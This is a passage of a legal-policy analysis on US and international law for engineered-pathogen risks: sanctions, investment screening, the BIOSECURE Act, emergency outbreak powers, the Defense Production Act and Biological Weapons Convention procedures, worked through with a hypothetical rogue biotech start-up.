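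- whether the AI developer or the customer is the exporter when a chatbot gives a foreign employee a controlled method
- whether restricted access to dangerous data, as in the proposed biosecurity data levels, ends the fundamental research exclusion

The last question could cause problems first. If NIH limited a dataset to approved users, a university might have to get export licenses for foreign students whom NIH had already approved. Commerce could prevent this by accepting NIH's approval in place of a license. For the other questions, worked examples would help more than another definition. A laboratory that followed the examples in good faith should not be penalized.

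### Sanctions on foreign suppliers and buyers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President freeze property and ban transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. A national emergency over weapons of mass destruction has been in effect since 1994. Since 2005, Executive Order 13382 has let the government freeze the assets of people who help spread such weapons. Willful violations of sanctions carry up to 20 years in prison.

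The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) could help with foreign DNA suppliers that a screening law would struggle to reach. If the President could connect the sales of a supplier that does not check its customers to a foreign threat, he could forbid Americans to buy from it, including those who receive no federal money.

Congress barred the President from using IEEPA to regulate "informational materials", which include publications, films and recordings in any format. A published paper about a virus would almost certainly qualify. A court would be unlikely to treat a vial of DNA as a publication, even though DNA carries information chemically. The Treasury Department, which administers most sanctions, limits the exception to works that already exist, so the exception would probably not protect an American who designed a virus to order for a sanctioned customer.

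The Supreme Court limited IEEPA in another way in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs. The ruling left ordinary sanctions in place because the statute expressly lets the President block and prohibit transactions. Under IEEPA, he could therefore ban imports from a careless DNA supplier but could not put a tariff on unscreened DNA. The decision also suggests that courts may reject attempts to find new powers in the statute's general wording.

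### Foreign investors and a fixed clock

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury Secretary chairs, reviews deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business. It also reviews some smaller investments in companies that handle critical technologies or sensitive personal data. Critical technologies include select agents and the biological items on the export control list, and some foreign investors in these companies must notify the committee before closing the deal. CFIUS can negotiate conditions, and the President can block a deal or undo one that has closed.

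CFIUS has 45 days to review a full notice and another 45 to investigate if it has concerns, with a 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. The President then has 15 days to decide. Baker suggests this process as a model for other national security reviews because companies know how long it will take, even when they dislike the result. Clearance also generally protects a deal from a second review, which gives companies a reason to file.

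The deadlines for investment review are less firm than they look, since the parties can withdraw and refile when the committee needs more time. If officials miss a danger in a merger, the government can sometimes force a sale later, but nobody can undo an infection. A similar review for dangerous biological research should keep the deadlines but require a written answer before the work starts, so that an overworked agency does not approve a project by failing to respond.

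### The BIOSECURE Act and outbound investment

The BIOSECURE Act, which became law on December 18, 2025, addresses American dependence on Chinese biotechnology. It restricts how federal agencies, and the contractors and grant recipients they pay, can use equipment and services from "biotechnology companies of concern". Covered items include laboratory instruments, software and data services, according to K&L Gates' *BIOSECURE Act* (2026). The definition of covered items is probably broad enough to include synthetic DNA.

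The White House budget office (OMB) must publish the first list of companies by December 18, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig, a company can qualify in two ways. The first is to work in biotechnology and already be on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the Section 1260H list. The second is for OMB to find that the company is controlled by, or acts for, a foreign adversary's government and poses a national security risk.

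If agencies use all the time the law allows, the bans will not begin until August or September 2028. Existing contracts get five more years, unless the supplier was already on the Pentagon's list when the act became law, as the gene-sequencing companies BGI and MGI were. Congress had a practical reason to allow so much time. Legal 500 cites a 2024 survey in which 79% of 124 biopharmaceutical companies had at least one contract or product with a Chinese manufacturer. A sudden break could interrupt supplies of medicines the country would need in an outbreak, though the act has an exception for declared public health emergencies.

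The other measure would restrict American money going to China. On October 22, 2026, Treasury proposed prohibiting covered US investments in Chinese biotechnology under the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. Final rules under the act are due by March 13, 2027. A pending bill would extend outbound investment screening to licensing deals, which American companies often use to acquire Chinese drugs.

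Both measures may reduce foreign access to American data, money and expertise. Neither requires anyone to check whether an experiment is dangerous.

### Why the Pentagon lost the WuXi AppTec case

Lists like these depend on findings about particular companies, and a court can reject a finding if the government misread the evidence. WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drugmakers, has more than 1,000 American customers. The Pentagon put it on the Section 1260H list on June 8, 2026, with a one-sentence explanation, and WuXi sued three days later. On August 7, in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily barred the government from enforcing the designation.

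An internal Pentagon report gave three grounds for the listing:

- A Chinese state body indirectly owned part of WuXi, because a fund tied to a state aviation company held a 5.32% stake.
- WuXi had links to China's defense science agency, because it had carried out studies with universities the agency supervises.
- WuXi had links to the Chinese military, because a subsidiary had carried out a study with a military hospital.

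The fund had put 5.32% of its money into WuXi shares. The court called the Pentagon's conclusion that the fund owned 5.32% of WuXi "flat-out wrong". WuXi calculated that the fund's shares had been worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company. The court did not need to adopt those figures, because the Pentagon's own sources showed the mistake.

The other two grounds came from one table of drug studies approved by China's science ministry. Drug companies had generally applied for the approvals and hospitals had hosted the studies, and the table listed WuXi and its subsidiaries only as a "Third-Party Laboratory". It also listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with one of those universities. The judge observed that the Pentagon's logic would make "a member of the Big Ten a Chinese military company".

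The judge acknowledged that courts give officials great deference on national security, but he could not defer to a fact that was not in the record or invent a better reason for the Pentagon. He left open whether a very small shareholding or routine laboratory work could ever justify a listing, because the Pentagon had never considered the question. He also found that WuXi was losing customers it might never win back, and that it could not recover its losses from the government even if it won the case.

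A lawyer preparing a similar designation, perhaps of a foreign DNA supplier, should have someone who did not write the report check every claim against its source. The report should explain why each fact satisfies the statute's wording. Backup grounds need separate evidence, since two of the Pentagon's three grounds failed because of the same table. Showing the company the unclassified evidence before the decision would also help. WuXi had offered to answer questions on the day the Pentagon listed it, and would probably have spotted the 5.32% error immediately.

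WuXi's win may not last, because the Pentagon removed it from its list in November but kept the right to add it again on better evidence. The Pentagon relisted Hesai Technology, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, in 2024, and Hesai later lost in court. OMB could also name WuXi under the BIOSECURE Act in December without a Pentagon listing. The court described such a listing as necessary under the Act and did not mention OMB's other route, so a lawyer should rely on the statute's text.

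### What would bring the start-up within these laws

In the test case, the start-up works in the United States on an unlisted virus. If its investors, staff and DNA supplier are all American, none of these tools is likely to stop it. BIS rules also restrict Americans' support for biological weapons work, and a prosecutor might try to use them against the founder who plans an attack. But those rules are aimed mainly at help for foreign programs, and section 175(a) is a much more natural charge. The analysis changes if the start-up has even one foreign or federal connection.

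| Added fact | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A foreign employee learns the production method, or the company emails it abroad | The company usually needs no license because the virus is unlisted, unless it knows of a weapons purpose or the recipient is under sanctions or other special restrictions |
| The company buys DNA from a foreign supplier under sanctions | The purchase is illegal, whatever the DNA is for |
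| A foreign investor takes control | CFIUS can review the deal and set conditions |
| The company wins a federal contract | The BIOSECURE Act may eventually limit the equipment and services it uses for that contract |
| The company invests in a Chinese biotechnology firm | The proposed Treasury rule might prohibit the investment but would not affect the virus |

Of these facts, only foreign control might lead the government to examine the reckless founders' whole project. If CFIUS found that the foreign owner created a national security risk, it could make an outside safety review a condition of the deal. But the investor might have no duty to notify CFIUS, because an unlisted virus is probably not a critical technology. The founders could also avoid the review by raising the same amount from an American investor.

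## Preparing emergency powers before an outbreak

Suppose nobody stopped the start-up in the test case, and its virus has begun to spread. Hospitals in two states are treating a severe illness that no standard test identifies. Laboratories sequence the virus and find signs of engineering, but nobody outside the company knows where it came from. The select agent rules don't require the start-up to report a release, because the virus is unlisted. Officials have to act before they know whether the outbreak was caused by a crime, an accident or a foreign attack.

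Most emergency powers do not depend on the cause. The table gives the main ones in roughly the order officials would need them.

| Power | Who decides, and when | What it allows | What it does not allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| State police power | A governor or health officer, under state law | Isolation, quarantine, testing and closure of premises | Action outside the state |
| Public Health Service Act, section 319 | The health secretary, on finding a public health emergency | Grants, contracts, investigations and relief from some deadlines, for 90 days at a time | Orders to people or companies |
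| Public Health Service Act, section 361 | The health department, mainly through CDC, to stop disease entering the country or crossing state lines | Inspection, disinfection, destruction of contaminated articles and some detention | Detention for a disease that is not on the President's list |
| Emergency use authorization | The health secretary, after a formal finding of an emergency or a potential one; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then rules on each product | Use of unapproved tests, drugs and vaccines | Use without evidence that the product may work |
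| PREP Act | The health secretary, on finding an emergency or a credible risk of one | Protection from most lawsuits over countermeasures such as vaccines | Protection for willful misconduct |
| Stafford Act | The President, usually at a governor's request | Federal money, supplies and staff for states | A general power to close businesses |
| National Emergencies Act | The President, who must name the statutes he will use | The powers in those statutes | Any power of its own |
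| 10 U.S.C. 282 and 18 U.S.C. 175a | The Attorney General asks; the Defense Secretary must agree | Military help to monitor, contain, disable or dispose of a weapon | Arrests, searches and seizures, in most cases |

### Closing premises and detaining people

State and local officials would act first, because states have a general power to protect public health that the federal government lacks. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on a man who refused a smallpox vaccination. A state health officer could probably close the start-up's laboratory on the day officials identified it. But many state legislatures cut back these powers after COVID-19, and in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), the Court blocked New York's attendance limits on religious services. Federal lawyers therefore need a current list of what each state's officials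 can order, and for how long.

Finding the laboratory is the harder problem. Batalis recommends detection methods that work on any pathogen, known or unknown, and a national plan that gives each department a role in tracing an agent to its source. Without them, officials may not know which laboratory to close, even if they have ample power to act.

The health secretary can issue a section 319 declaration quickly, since it requires little more than a finding that a disease presents an emergency. The declaration mostly provides flexibility rather than money, because the emergency fund it makes available has rarely held much.

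Section 361 is the main federal power over people. CDC can detain someone it reasonably believes has a listed disease if the person is moving between states or is likely to infect others who will move between states. CDC's rules require the agency to reassess a detention order within 72 hours.

The list in the President's executive order names diseases such as plague and smallpox, but it also includes "severe acute respiratory syndromes," a category that covers dangerous respiratory illnesses that spread between people, whichever virus causes them. COVID-19 fell into that category without any change to the order, and so would a new engineered virus that attacked the lungs. If the start-up's virus attacked the nervous system instead, the President might have to amend the list before CDC could detain anyone. A lawyer can draft that one-paragraph amendment now.

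CDC has had little practice with federal quarantine orders. Its January 2020 order quarantining 195 Americans evacuated from Wuhan was its first in more than fifty years.

### Authorizing tests and treatments

A section 319 declaration is not enough for emergency use authorization, which requires a separate finding. After that finding, the FDA can authorize a product if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, its benefits outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available.

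An emergency declaration can slow the response as well as speed it up. After the health secretary's declaration of February 4, 2020, hospital and university laboratories that had developed their own COVID-19 tests needed FDA authorization to use them. The CDC had the only authorized test for most of that month, and many state laboratories could not get it to work. The FDA relaxed its policy on February 29. The first tests for an unknown virus will probably come from whichever laboratories sequence it, so a lawyer should draft a similarly relaxed policy along with the declaration.

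The PREP Act protects those who make, distribute or give countermeasures, and it generally sends injured patients to a federal compensation fund instead of a court. It would not protect the start-up or the DNA supplier if a neighbor caught the virus and sued, because the claim would be about the virus's escape from a laboratory, not the use of a vaccine or drug. The secretary can issue a PREP Act declaration on the basis of a credible risk, before anyone falls ill.

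### Disaster aid and military help

Under the Stafford Act, the President can declare an "emergency" whenever he decides that states need federal help. Declaring a "major disaster" makes more aid available, but the term covers only natural catastrophes and fires, floods or explosions of any cause. President Trump approved major disaster declarations for COVID-19 in every state in 2020. An engineered virus is much harder to call natural, so a careful lawyer would start with an emergency declaration. Aid under an emergency declaration normally stops at $5 million, but the President can exceed that limit if he finds a continuing need, and must then report to Congress.

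A National Emergencies Act proclamation works only in combination with other laws. The COVID-19 proclamation of March 13, 2020, named a power to waive Medicare and Medicaid rules, and that power also required a section 319 declaration. Lawyers should therefore prepare the documents as a set, since one missing signature can delay the rest.

Military help under section 282 depends more than the other emergency powers on what caused the outbreak, because it supports the Justice Department in enforcing the laws against biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. The Attorney General and the Defense Secretary must agree that there is an emergency, that civilian expertise is not readily available and that the military's special skills are necessary. The Defense Secretary must also find that helping will not harm military readiness. Soldiers may join in an arrest or search only in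 narrow circumstances, such as when lives are in immediate danger and civilian officers cannot act.

If the founder released the virus on purpose, the Attorney General's request for military help fits the statute well. If the release was reckless, there may be no weapons crime to enforce, and the Pentagon would do better to send doctors and equipment under the Stafford Act. Officials will not know in the first days whether the release was deliberate. The Attorney General could rely on signs that the virus was engineered to ask for help, but should record that basis and reconsider it as soon as investigators find the source.

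### What the Defense Production Act can do

The Defense Production Act (DPA) defines "national defense" to include emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act. Such preparedness covers natural, accidental and deliberate hazards, so officials can use the DPA before they know where the virus came from.

The "warning order" article advises lawyers to work through the Defense Production Act in advance, find the sections they might need and ask who would object. The results of applying this advice to this outbreak differ for each part of the act.

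Priority orders are the fastest tool. They let the government require a company to accept its contract and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an agency responding to a disaster that has already happened can require a company to accept or reject an order in as little as six hours. Officials could use such an order to get test materials from a manufacturer that already has a backlog of orders. The health department runs a separate system for health resources, so officials should decide now which department handles synthetic DNA.

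The Congressional Research Service says these powers require findings that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without serious hardship in the civilian market. But the statute requires those findings only for control over the general distribution of a material. A single priority contract needs only the broader finding that it is necessary or appropriate for national defense. Lawyers can satisfy either reading by drafting findings that meet the stricter test.

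Expanding supply takes much longer. Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government offer loans, purchase commitments and subsidies, and Congress provided $10 billion for DPA use during the pandemic. But when President Trump announced $150 million in DPA money for fuel production in October 2026, an energy adviser quoted in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* expected no short-term benefit, because refineries need months to bring units back. Vaccine factories present a similar problem, so Title III can help the country prepare for an outbreak but will do little in the first weeks of one.

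Voluntary agreements, which let competitors cooperate with some protection from antitrust law, are the best argument for preparing early because they take months to set up. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's agreement for pandemic medical supplies took effect in August 2020, five months after the national emergency began. A 2026 agreement on munitions was no faster. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* described just the step that launched the process as nine months in the making.

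If DNA suppliers agreed to search their past orders for pieces of the outbreak virus and share any matches, investigators might find the start-up even if it had split its order among several suppliers. The companies could decide in advance what to search, who sees the results and how to protect other customers' designs. But any supplier could refuse to join, including the one the start-up used.

Industry surveys would also help most if officials conducted them before an outbreak. In November 2026, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to find what is holding back 3D printing in the defense industry, according to Newsroom America. A similar survey could show who makes synthetic DNA in the United States, how much they can produce and who owns benchtop synthesizers. Officials might also be able to use their survey power to collect reports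 from AI developers.

The record from COVID-19 only partly supports the advice. In March 2020 President Trump invoked the DPA to make General Motors build ventilators, and the health department then ordered 30,000 of them for $489 million. But the company had already begun work with a ventilator maker, so it is hard to know how much invoking the DPA added. According to Ankura's *5 Key Takeaways From The House Financial Services Committee Hearing* (2025), Representative Warren Davidson said at a 2025 hearing that the pandemic had "exposed a reactive posture", and the delay over voluntary agreements fits that description well.

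The Defense Production Act no longer lets the President requisition property. Levin (2025) told a House subcommittee that the original act included this power but that Congress let it lapse after the Korean War. An official who wanted to seize a company's synthesizers would need authority under another law.

### Whether the DPA is in force

Most of the Defense Production Act was in force in early December 2026, but only until December 11. In section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap funding law, Congress had moved the expiry date back from September 30. The President signed the law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

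Government funding runs out on the same day. In early December, lawmakers had not agreed on spending totals, as Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts a large year-end package, another short extension or a mix of the two, but says a partial shutdown is possible. Congress could also extend the DPA in the annual defense bill, as it did in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

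A lapse is a realistic possibility. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two in the last forty years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and one in the autumn of 2025. The effects would be uneven:

- Companies would still have to carry out priority contracts that the government placed before the lapse. The law firm Haynes Boone points to section 717(c), which preserves existing obligations.
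- Voluntary agreements, the liability shield for companies that obey DPA orders and the review of foreign investments would continue, because the Congressional Research Service lists their sections among the four that do not expire.
- Agencies could not rely on the DPA for new priority orders or new Title III deals.

If an outbreak began on December 12, the government could therefore have permission to talk to suppliers together but no power to require them to fill its orders first. Every DPA draft should state the expiry date on its first page and include a fallback, such as an ordinary contract with a bonus for fast delivery.

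H.R. 7688, a House bill to renew the act through September 2031, would also limit the President's use of priority orders to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A section 319 declaration would then become the first step toward a priority order in most outbreaks. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0, but it too will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it.

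### How courts treat old statutes in new emergencies

In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, because a strike threatened weapons production for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Congress had passed laws that allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them.

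Lawyers judge emergency orders using Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). A President has the most power when Congress has authorized the act, less certain power when Congress has been silent, and the least when he acts against Congress's will. Quarantine for a listed disease is in the strongest category because Congress has authorized it. Seizing a supplier's synthesizers might be in the weakest, since a company could argue that Congress rejected such seizures when it let the requisition power lapse. The government would answer that Congress did not forbid seizures in a pandemic by letting the power lapse after a war.

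The most important modern case, *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), concerns section 361. In September 2020, CDC used the section to stop landlords from evicting many tenants, arguing that evicted people would move in with others and spread COVID-19. The section allows regulations that the government judges "necessary" to stop disease crossing borders, and gives examples such as fumigation and the destruction of infected animals. The Supreme Court held that these examples limit the general words. Each example deals with the disease directly, while the link between an eviction and an infection in another state was remote.

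The Court added that Congress must speak clearly when it gives an agency power of "vast economic and political significance". The Court adopted the name "major questions doctrine" for this rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). CDC's order had covered at least 80% of the country, under a 1944 statute that nobody had used that way.

Two decisions on the same day in January 2022 show how the doctrine can lead to different results for similar measures. The Court blocked a workplace safety rule that required about 84 million employees to get vaccinated or tested regularly. It allowed a vaccination rule for staff at hospitals and other facilities that take Medicare and Medicaid money, because protecting patients was close to the health department's ordinary work.

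An emergency order on synthetic biology will have a better chance in court if it is narrow, short-lived and aimed at the virus. Judges may also tolerate more in the first week than in the eleventh month, when Congress has had time to act. Still, an order can have most of its effect before any court rules. Truman's government held the steel mills for about three weeks before a trial judge ordered their return. A bad order may therefore cause harm that a later ruling cannot undo, which is a reason for lawyers to be strict about the legal basis at the start.

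### What a lawyer can write in advance

The simplest preparation is to draft the documents in advance, with blanks for the facts. The drafts should include each declaration in the table, an amendment to the quarantine list, the FDA testing policy, a model priority order, and delegations showing who can sign if the first official is ill. The first documents issued should describe "a disease of unknown origin" and avoid the word "attack", because few of the powers require an attack and a company or defendant could later quote a mistaken claim of one against the government.

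The drafts are of little use without a record of findings. As in the WuXi case, a court will generally judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time. For each element of the statute, the record should give the evidence and its source, and state how confident the experts are and what they don't know. It should also explain why milder measures would not be enough, and set a date for reviewing the order. A scientist should be able to complete the first version in an afternoon.

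The list of objectors should include people who oppose the Defense Production Act itself. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have used the act to subsidize favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". His complaint is mainly about subsidies, but a company fighting a public health order could use the same argument.

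| Likely objector | Argument | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| A DNA supplier | The statute does not cover its product, and the order takes its property without payment | Evidence linking the product to the virus; a narrow order with an end date |
| An AI developer | No statute covers its service, and the order restricts speech | A voluntary request, limited to the dangerous capability |
| A quarantined traveler | The government has no good reason to think the traveler is infected | Individual medical evidence and a fast review |
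| A governor | Washington cannot force state officials to carry out a federal program | An agreement on who will enforce what |
| A critic of the DPA | Public health is not national defense | The statutory definition and its link to the Stafford Act |
| Another federal agency | The power belongs to that agency | Signed delegations that settle the question |

The last objector may cause the longest delay, because agencies can argue for days without going near a court.

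### Stopping a DNA supplier or an AI service within hours

Officials would probably begin by phoning suppliers of synthetic DNA and asking them not to sell pieces of the outbreak virus. Few companies would want to sell them during an outbreak. A supplier that already screens orders could add the virus to its software the same day and refuse any that match, but one that does not screen might have no quick way to comply.

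If a supplier refused, a health officer in its home state might be able to issue the fastest binding order. At the federal level, the best argument for such an order rests on section 361 of the Public Health Service Act. The government has used that section to stop sales before. In 1975 the FDA banned the sale of small turtles, which carry salmonella. In June 2003, about a week after CDC learned of a monkeypox outbreak, CDC and the FDA banned the sale of prairie dogs and barred imports of African rodents. In its ruling on the eviction moratorium, the Supreme Court treated bans on selling disease-carrying animals as a normal use of the law.

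A supplier would reply that a tube of DNA, unlike a turtle, usually carries no infection. The government could answer that this DNA has no other important use and can be turned into an infectious virus in one step. The government would have a reasonable chance of defending a ban on sequences that match the outbreak virus, but a poor chance of defending an order to close the whole company. No court has decided either question.

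The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a weaker basis. Commerce Department rules let the department direct a company to stop making an item, and the government used the act in April 2020 to hold back exports of masks and gloves. But the purpose was to allocate scarce goods. Synthetic DNA might not be scarce, and a judge could easily conclude that an order to stop making it was really a safety ban.

Stopping the supplier is worth doing because it could prevent a second batch or a copycat, but it would not cure anyone or slow a virus that already spreads between people. Getting the supplier's records is more urgent because they could identify the start-up.

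Emergency authority over an AI service is weaker still. A chatbot's answer is not a contaminated article, and no emergency statute mentions AI models. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close facilities for wire communication, but only after he proclaims a war or the threat of one. In other national emergencies, it covers only radio stations and devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. A lawyer could try to stretch either provision to cover a data center, but would then face objections under both the major questions doctrine and the First Amendment.

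Anthropic switched off its models for everyone after the Commerce Department's export letter in June, but one developer's response does not establish that the government has the power to order a domestic shutdown. Another company might ask a court for a temporary order blocking such a letter on the day it arrived.

Officials have a clearer way to protect the evidence. Under the Stored Communications Act, investigators can require a communications provider to preserve a customer's records for 90 days, and renew the request once, without going to a judge. They would normally need a warrant to read the chats. Even if the act doesn't cover chatbots, a developer that received a request during an outbreak would have little reason to delete the logs. But the request has to identify an account, and investigators won't know whose records to ask for until someone traces the virus to the start-up.

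## Responding to a foreign attack under international law

In the test case, the virus came from an American start-up, but until investigators trace it there, some officials will suspect a foreign government or a terrorist group abroad. They would have some reason to. A US government report concluded in April 2025 that North Korea has an offensive program that includes genetically engineered agents, and that Iran still intends to research biological weapons, according to The Washington Times (2025). Officials who acted on this suspicion too soon could punish a country for a crime or an accident at an American company.

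### What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids

Under Article I of the BWC, states promise never to make, acquire or keep a biological agent or toxin unless a protective or other peaceful purpose justifies its type and quantity. Lawyers call this a general-purpose test because it depends on what the agent is for, not whether it is on a list. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, but would have trouble justifying far more than the tests require.

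The Biological Weapons Convention's ban covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production". Alexanian, Berman and colleagues argue in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* that these words include agents made from synthetic DNA. The treaty's preamble supports this reading, since it states the aim to "exclude completely" the use of biological agents as weapons. So does the parties' agreement at the 2011 review conference that Article I applies to all relevant scientific developments. The same reasoning covers a virus designed by an AI model, because the design method is part of its method of production, and a government would be unlikely to succeed in arguing otherwise.

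The treaty is less clear about the stage before anyone makes an agent. Under it, as under the US criminal statute, a sequence file is not an agent, and an AI model that proposes sequences is not a means of delivering one. Article III bars a party from transferring agents to "any recipient whatsoever" and from helping other states or international organizations to make them. A government that gave another government a weapon design would therefore break the treaty even if it sent no virus. The assistance clause would not clearly apply if the government gave the design to a terrorist group, because it does not mention private groups.

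The larger weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is that nobody checks compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organization with inspectors, while the BWC has a small support office. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union, a party to the BWC, blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

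States negotiated a verification protocol in the 1990s, but the United States rejected it in 2001. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) explains that some specialists now doubt true verification is possible, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon. An inspector would have to prove purpose from ordinary materials, as prosecutors must with the start-up.

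The BWC also has no clear rule for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Alexanian and colleagues read the treaty as requiring effective controls on synthetic nucleic acids, and they recommend screening as the way to comply. They also want the parties to state that screening is consistent with the treaty. A government without a screening law could argue that the treaty lets it choose its own measures. The United States is in a weak position to object while federal screening rules leave out privately funded buyers.

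### The procedures available after an outbreak

Several international procedures could help the United States test its suspicion.

| Provision | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| BWC, Article IV | Each state must prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory | Governments choose their own measures |
| BWC, Article V | States must consult and cooperate to solve problems; any party can ask for a formal meeting | The meeting cannot compel anyone to open a laboratory |
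| BWC, Article VI | A state can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate | Any permanent member can veto an investigation |
| BWC, Article VII | States must help a party that the Council decides a violation has endangered | The duty depends on a Council decision |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Every UN member must refrain from supporting private groups that seek biological weapons, and must adopt laws and controls against them | No inspectors |
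| The UN Secretary-General's mechanism | Experts can investigate an alleged use at any member's request | They need consent to enter a country |

Resolution 1540 matters most if the suspect is a private group. The BWC is a treaty between states, and INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* describes the resolution as only partly filling the resulting gap. But the resolution binds countries outside the BWC and bars governments from giving private groups "any form of support", which should cover sharing a weapon design, something Article III might miss.

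The complaint procedures have a poor record. In 1997 Cuba used Article V to accuse the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft, and the resulting meeting could not reach a firm conclusion. Russia called another meeting in 2022 over alleged weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Delegations from 89 countries attended, and the US government called the claims "absurd and false", according to HSToday's *U.S. Refutes Russia's Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine* (2022). Russia then complained to the Security Council under Article VI. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while three members voted against and ten abstained.

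The Secretary-General's mechanism is more promising because it does not need the Council's approval. The outbreak is in the United States, so Washington could admit the experts. They could sample patients and confirm that someone had engineered the virus, which would persuade more governments than an American statement. They could not enter a suspect country's laboratories without that country's consent. UN experts investigated in Syria under the mechanism in 2013 and confirmed a sarin attack, but they had no mandate to say who carried it out. No UN team has yet used the mechanism to investigate a biological attack.

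In October 2026, Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked the UN Secretary-General to review the mechanism's rules, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The rules date from 1989, before modern gene sequencing, so an update could be useful. It could also let those governments add conditions that make an investigation harder to start.

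American lawyers should also prepare for other countries to use these procedures against the United States. If the start-up's virus spread to Canada, Canada could ask whether the United States had met its Article IV duty to prevent biological weapons on its territory. In the harmful version of the case, the US government could point to its criminal statutes and the select agent rules. In the reckless version, there may have been no weapon, so the BWC might not apply, but the government would still have to explain why nobody had regulated the company.

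### Where the Geneva talks stand

BWC members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty, and it must report to a review conference in 2027. The group held its ninth session in Geneva from August 17 to 21, 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports, describes a draft that would create one body to advise on science and another to promote peaceful cooperation.

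Delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text when the session ended. That agreement could still be lost, because the group works by consensus and agreement on a paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. The remaining disputes are also old. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies transfer controls as especially contested. Some states want easier access to biological materials and expertise, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports.

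On verification, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all members. By the last day, delegates had settled nearly all of the wording on what future verification talks would cover. But the draft would create another working group to develop possible measures, so even success in December would leave inspections years away.

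The final session is scheduled for December 7 to 11. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Some delegates have privately discussed moving the work to another forum.

### The American proposal for verification with AI

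President Trump surprised diplomats in September 2025 when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel saw a political opening, since the United States had resisted verification for decades and even Russia called the idea "brilliant", but he warned that AI would not solve the verification problem by itself.

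The follow-up had little substance. American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva on December 15, 2025, and the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first topic. According to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the blog The Trench by a veteran observer of the BWC, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested at the event that AI could improve the voluntary reports states file, flag worrying research and help to screen DNA orders. He said it might "possibly support eventual verification measures", but his closing remarks on verification did not mention AI. The United States had not submitted a working paper on the idea.

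The 2025 proposal for an AI-run verification system does not appear to have advanced much since. When the August 2026 session opened, Iran was the only country to have submitted a working paper for it. In September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would not join global regulation of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme", according to The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully*. He did not withdraw the proposal, but a verification system that everyone trusts would need shared rules for the AI that runs it.

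AI software could compare a country's scientific papers, equipment purchases and declarations, and identify contradictions worth asking about. It could not tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant with the same equipment, and INSS warns that attackers could adapt the same algorithms to evade detection. The BWC also has no inspectors to investigate what the software finds.

The United States and China agreed in late September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, with another exchange due by November. It is unclear from the public announcements whether biology is on the agenda. If US officials suspected China of an attack, they might be able to use the channel to ask about it quickly and privately, but lawyers should also plan to use ordinary diplomatic and military contacts.

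### Proving who was responsible

An accusation against a foreign state combines three claims: that someone released the virus deliberately or let it escape, that a particular laboratory made it, and that the state is legally responsible. Biological evidence mostly helps identify the laboratory.

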